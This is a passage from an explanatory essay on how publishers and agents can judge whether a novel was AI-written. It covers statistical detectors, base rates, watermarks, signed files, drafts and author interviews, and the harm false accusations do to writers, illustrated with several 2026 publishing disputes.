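| Mixed | 40% | 40% |
| Ornate | 10% | 40% |

A detector that sees only the style has to choose which styles to flag. If it flags ornate pages, it catches 40% of the models' pages and wrongly flags 10% of people's, a difference of 30 percentage points. If it also flags mixed pages, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 50%, which is again a difference of 30 points. No other choice does better. The total variation distance is this largest possible difference, taken over every set of texts that a detector could flag. Therefore, for any detector,

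true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of model texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. If the distance is zero, the two rates must be equal, so a detector that catches 90% of model texts also flags 90% of human ones. Flagging 90% of all texts at random would work just as well.

Two particular texts can be identical even when the distance is large. People write some ornate pages, and the text of an ornate page doesn't show whether a person wrote it. A detector must give identical pages the same result, so it can only give odds. In this example, an ornate page is four times as likely to come from a model as from a person.

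The distance between two kinds of text can be large even when people can't tell them apart. In a January 2026 study described by SmarterArticles, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote excerpts of about 100 words from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. When 119 people were shown an original beside a rewrite, they chose correctly in 297 of 595 attempts, no better than guessing. A simple program that looked only at individual words was right about 98% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of text, 98% accuracy means that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 96 percentage points, so the distance is at least about that large.

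The program relied partly on the model's tendency to use fancier words, such as "remarked" where the novelist had written "said". The test was easy, though, because the originals were around a century old and nobody had tried to disguise the model's style. A novelist who edits a model's draft, or tells it to copy a particular style, reduces the difference between its wording and a human's. If the model supplies only the plot and the novelist writes every sentence, the wording may contain no trace of the model.

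A whole novel offers far more evidence than one page, but less than its length suggests, because one author's pages aren't independent samples. If they were, 300 pages would easily be enough to distinguish a writer who is ornate on 10% of pages from one who is ornate on 40%. But a person who naturally writes ornate prose will do so throughout the book, and a detector that is wrong about page 1 will probably be wrong about page 200 for the same reason.

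### How much a flag proves

Even with a very good detector, around half the texts it flags can be human-written. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. An agency receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 1,000 are AI-written. The detector flags 900 of the AI-written manuscripts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so a flagged manuscript has a 91% chance of being AI-written. If only 100 of the 10,000 are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 99 human ones, and the chance falls to 48%.

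| Share of manuscripts that are AI-written | Chance that a flagged one is AI-written |
|---|---|
| One in 3 | 98% |
| One in 10 | 91% |
| One in 100 | 48% |
| One in 1,000 | 8% |

The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% to 1%) in every row, but how confident an agent should be also depends on how common AI-written manuscripts were to begin with.

Nobody knows that figure for novels, and it depends on what counts as AI-written. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on a survey of 258 published British novelists, a third of whom said they used AI in their writing process, mainly for tasks such as looking things up. An agent who took that third as the share of AI-written manuscripts would trust a flag too much. Falade says he uses AI only for research, and a detector that works from the wording can't show whether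 he looked something up in a chatbot or a library.

People also tend to run several detectors and remember the one that flagged the text. Another novel, *Wild Horse Country* by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, ran into trouble in 2026 over concerns that she had used AI to draft it. Kathleen Schmidt, who posted a report of the case on Substack, asked why Pangram's detector had flagged the book when two others hadn't. If all three detectors had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, one flag and two passes would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 divided by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99), so the two passes would roughly cancel out the flag. If Pangram's detector is much more accurate than the others, its flag should count for more, but an agent would need the detectors' error rates on novels to know how much more.

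Counts of stylistic habits are even weaker evidence. SmarterArticles reports that a journalist put Falade's manuscript through software that counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences using the pattern "not X, but Y". Those numbers mean little unless we know how often other crime novelists use both.

### Watermarks

A company can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed one well-known method. The software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green one. The division changes with every word, so no particular word looks suspiciously common.

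Someone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 200 words without knowing the key will use about 100 green ones. A person would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million passages, so a count that high is strong evidence that the model wrote the text. A watermark can therefore give a much lower false-positive rate than a detector that relies on style, and it doesn't penalise people whose style resembles a model's.

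A watermark shows that a model chose much of the wording, but not who had the ideas or whether anyone checked them. A novelist who asked a model to correct the grammar of a finished chapter might get back a watermarked chapter. The absence of a watermark proves much less, because a writer can rephrase the text or use a model that doesn't add one, including a model that runs on their own computer. If one manuscript in ten is AI-written and 60% of those carry a watermark, a manuscript without a watermark still has about a 4% chance of being AI-written, compared with 10% before the test.

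The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, and a voluntary code of practice sets out ways to do so. The law exempts tools that only help with standard editing. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

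### Signed files and metadata

Unlike a watermark, which is hidden in the wording, a digital signature is attached to the file. Software calculates a short code from the file's exact contents and signs the code with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's owner signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. If a trusted outside service adds the date, the author can also prove that the draft existed by that date.

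A signed, dated draft would be very strong evidence of human authorship if it came from before 2020, when no model could write a publishable novel. A date in 2025 shows only that the draft existed then, not how it was written, since a novelist can type out a chatbot's chapter in a word processor and sign the result.

Ordinary metadata, the information that software stores with a file, has a similar limit. The Canadian publisher Les Éditions du Boréal cut ties with the novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), the publisher said it could not establish exactly how AI had been used. Such a marker might mean that a model wrote a chapter or only that it corrected the punctuation, a difference that would matter to most readers.

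### Drafts, notes and messages

Drafts are useful evidence of authorship because most novels change a lot as their authors write them. A series of drafts might contain an abandoned subplot, a character whose name changes, or a clumsy paragraph that improves over several months. People who copy out a finished text have no reason to produce such drafts unless they expect someone to ask for them.

Drafts are strong evidence of authorship only if few dishonest authors can produce them. Suppose 80% of honest authors can show a convincing series of drafts, but only 5% of authors who secretly had a model write the book can. The drafts then have a likelihood ratio of 16, and a literary agent who started with even odds should be 94% confident that the author wrote the book. If agents begin to demand drafts, dishonest authors will prepare them, perhaps by asking the model for early versions. If half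 of them succeed, the ratio drops to 1.6, and the agent should be only 62% confident.

Software that records every keystroke makes faking authorship harder, because it shows whether a chapter was written over weeks or pasted in all at once. But someone could still retype a model's text from another screen. At 40 words a minute, typing a 90,000-word novel takes 37.5 hours. A convincing forgery would also need pauses, deletions and rewritten scenes, but even several hundred hours of work would be worthwhile for a $2 million deal. Keystroke records are more convincing for a short story that pays $200, because there is less to gain from forging them.

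Messages to friends are harder to backdate than drafts on the author's own computer. People can change the dates on their own files fairly easily, but a WhatsApp message also exists on the recipient's phone. If Falade discussed a scene with a friend a year before he submitted the book, the friend can confirm it. The message would be good evidence that he had been working on the scene, but weaker evidence of who worded it, unless he had sent the passage itself or discussed particular sentences.

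The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel herself. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, confirmed in a letter to colleagues that Mertens had shared 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, but wrote that there was still "a significant question-mark over the novel". The drafts must count in Mertens's favour, since she would look more suspicious without them. How much they count depends on what they contain, because 11 drafts might record a person developing their own book or revising one that a model wrote.

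### Asking the author

An agent can also ask the author questions, such as why the hero trusts his cousin, or which scene was hardest to get right and what it looked like before. People who have spent two years on a novel can usually say a lot about it, including things that never reached the page. Unlike a folder of drafts, their answers are hard to prepare in advance if the agent chooses the questions.

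Good answers show that the author knows the book well, but not necessarily that they wrote it. Someone who guided a model closely through 20 revisions could answer nearly all of these questions. Poor answers are ambiguous too. Authors forget why they made a choice three years ago, and a nervous person may explain their own work badly. Falade's agents lost confidence when parts of his account changed, but honest people also change details when asked again, especially if they didn't expect the first conversation to matter. An agent should ask how much more often dishonest authors change details.

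A supervised writing test would distinguish better between the possibilities. The agent could ask the author to sit in a room without internet access and draft a new scene with the same characters. The agent would then have to compare it with an early draft of the manuscript, because few novelists write finished prose in an afternoon. Some good novelists would still do badly, and a skilled writer who had used a model anyway might do well. The test would at least show whether the author could write this kind of book, which matters to a publisher who is paying for another one.

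It matters how early an agent asks for these things. Before the auction, a conversation about drafts would have taken everyone a few hours. By the end of July, any doubt about the novel affected Minotaur, several British bidders and Falade's reputation.

### Who pays for suspicion

Almost all the harm from a false accusation falls on the author. A publisher that drops an honest novelist can buy another novel, but the novelist may not get another offer. If wrongly dropping an honest author does four times as much harm as publishing one AI-written novel, a publisher should drop a book only when it is more than 80% sure that a model wrote it. A flag that justifies only 48% confidence is far from enough to drop the book, but it is a good reason to ask to see the drafts.

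Publishers also face pressure to act before they know much. Earlier in 2026, Hachette dropped Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use. Readers had complained about its prose for months, but the company acted only after the New York Times showed it evidence, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). An agent who saw this may withdraw a disputed book quickly, even if the author is probably telling the truth.

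Some writers are more likely to be suspected than others. Falade, who is Black, believes that his race was part of the reason people doubted him, and Arts Lounge NYC reports that other writers see a pattern of people treating such allegations against writers of colour as proven. The available evidence can't show what motivated the editor in his case. But uneven checking would do harm even with an unbiased detector. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 honest authors, and publishers scan half the manuscripts from the first group and a tenth from the second. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag, on average, five authors in the first group and one in the second. Anyone who looked only at the flags might conclude that the first group cheats five times as often.

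Detectors can also be less accurate for some writers. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary.

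Later detectors may be much better, but even a modest difference in false-positive rates between groups matters. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and a tenth of all texts are AI-written, a flagged text has a 91% chance of being AI-written when the false-positive rate is 1%. If that rate is 5% for second-language writers, the chance for their flagged texts is only 67%. A publisher who treats the two flags alike will wrongly reject honest second-language writers at five times the rate of other honest writers. Second-language writers also have the most to gain from a model that corrects their grammar, so a ban on all AI help harms them more even when every detector works perfectly.

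Authors who are never accused are burdened too. Plagiarism Today advises them to save every draft, keep their research notes, disclose any use of AI and back everything up. This advice is sensible, but it means writers have to document private work for strangers. It is also harder to follow for someone who writes on borrowed computers or throws away old notebooks. Some writers will avoid em dashes or fancy words to look human, which won't improve their books. Writers who disclose AI use may face the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured.

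### If nobody can tell

Plagiarism Today notes that people often ask in such cases why anyone should care whether a model wrote a book if the book is good. The argument is that a difference no reader can detect can't matter.

This is mostly right about the pleasure of reading a crime novel. *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* is presented as fiction, so readers who want a gripping story lose little if a model wrote it. Editors who admired the manuscript in June had no reason to find its jokes less funny in August. Some readers care whether a novel about a Nigerian in Texas draws on the author's own experience, but it can do so even if the author used a model for the wording.

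But Minotaur was buying more than a pleasant read. In the United States, purely AI-generated text doesn't qualify for copyright. If a person wrote one of two identical novels and a model wrote the other, the publisher could stop anyone from copying the first but not the second. That difference would be worth millions of dollars if the book sold well, although no reader could see it in the text. The deal also covered a second novel, so Minotaur was betting on Falade's ability to write one. An author who got one excellent book out of a model might get another, but the publisher would want to know that the author planned to write it that way.

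The objection also assumes that if people can't tell from a text who wrote it, they can never find out. A stolen painting looks the same as it did before the theft, but buyers still check who owned it because a sales record or a witness may turn up later. A novelist's chat history, a friend's phone or a confession could settle who wrote a book long after every detector had failed.

The objection does hold against rules that nobody can enforce. A publisher that bans all use of AI but can't detect careful use will lose authors who admit to it and keep those who hide it well. For a novel, it may do better to ask for less proof and rely more on the contract. The author could state there exactly what a model contributed and agree to repay the advance if the statement is false. The publisher could then hold the author to account without having to determine from the prose what a model wrote. Mertens's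 agency had already banned AI use in its agreement with her, but O'Keefe still had to decide whether to believe she had complied.
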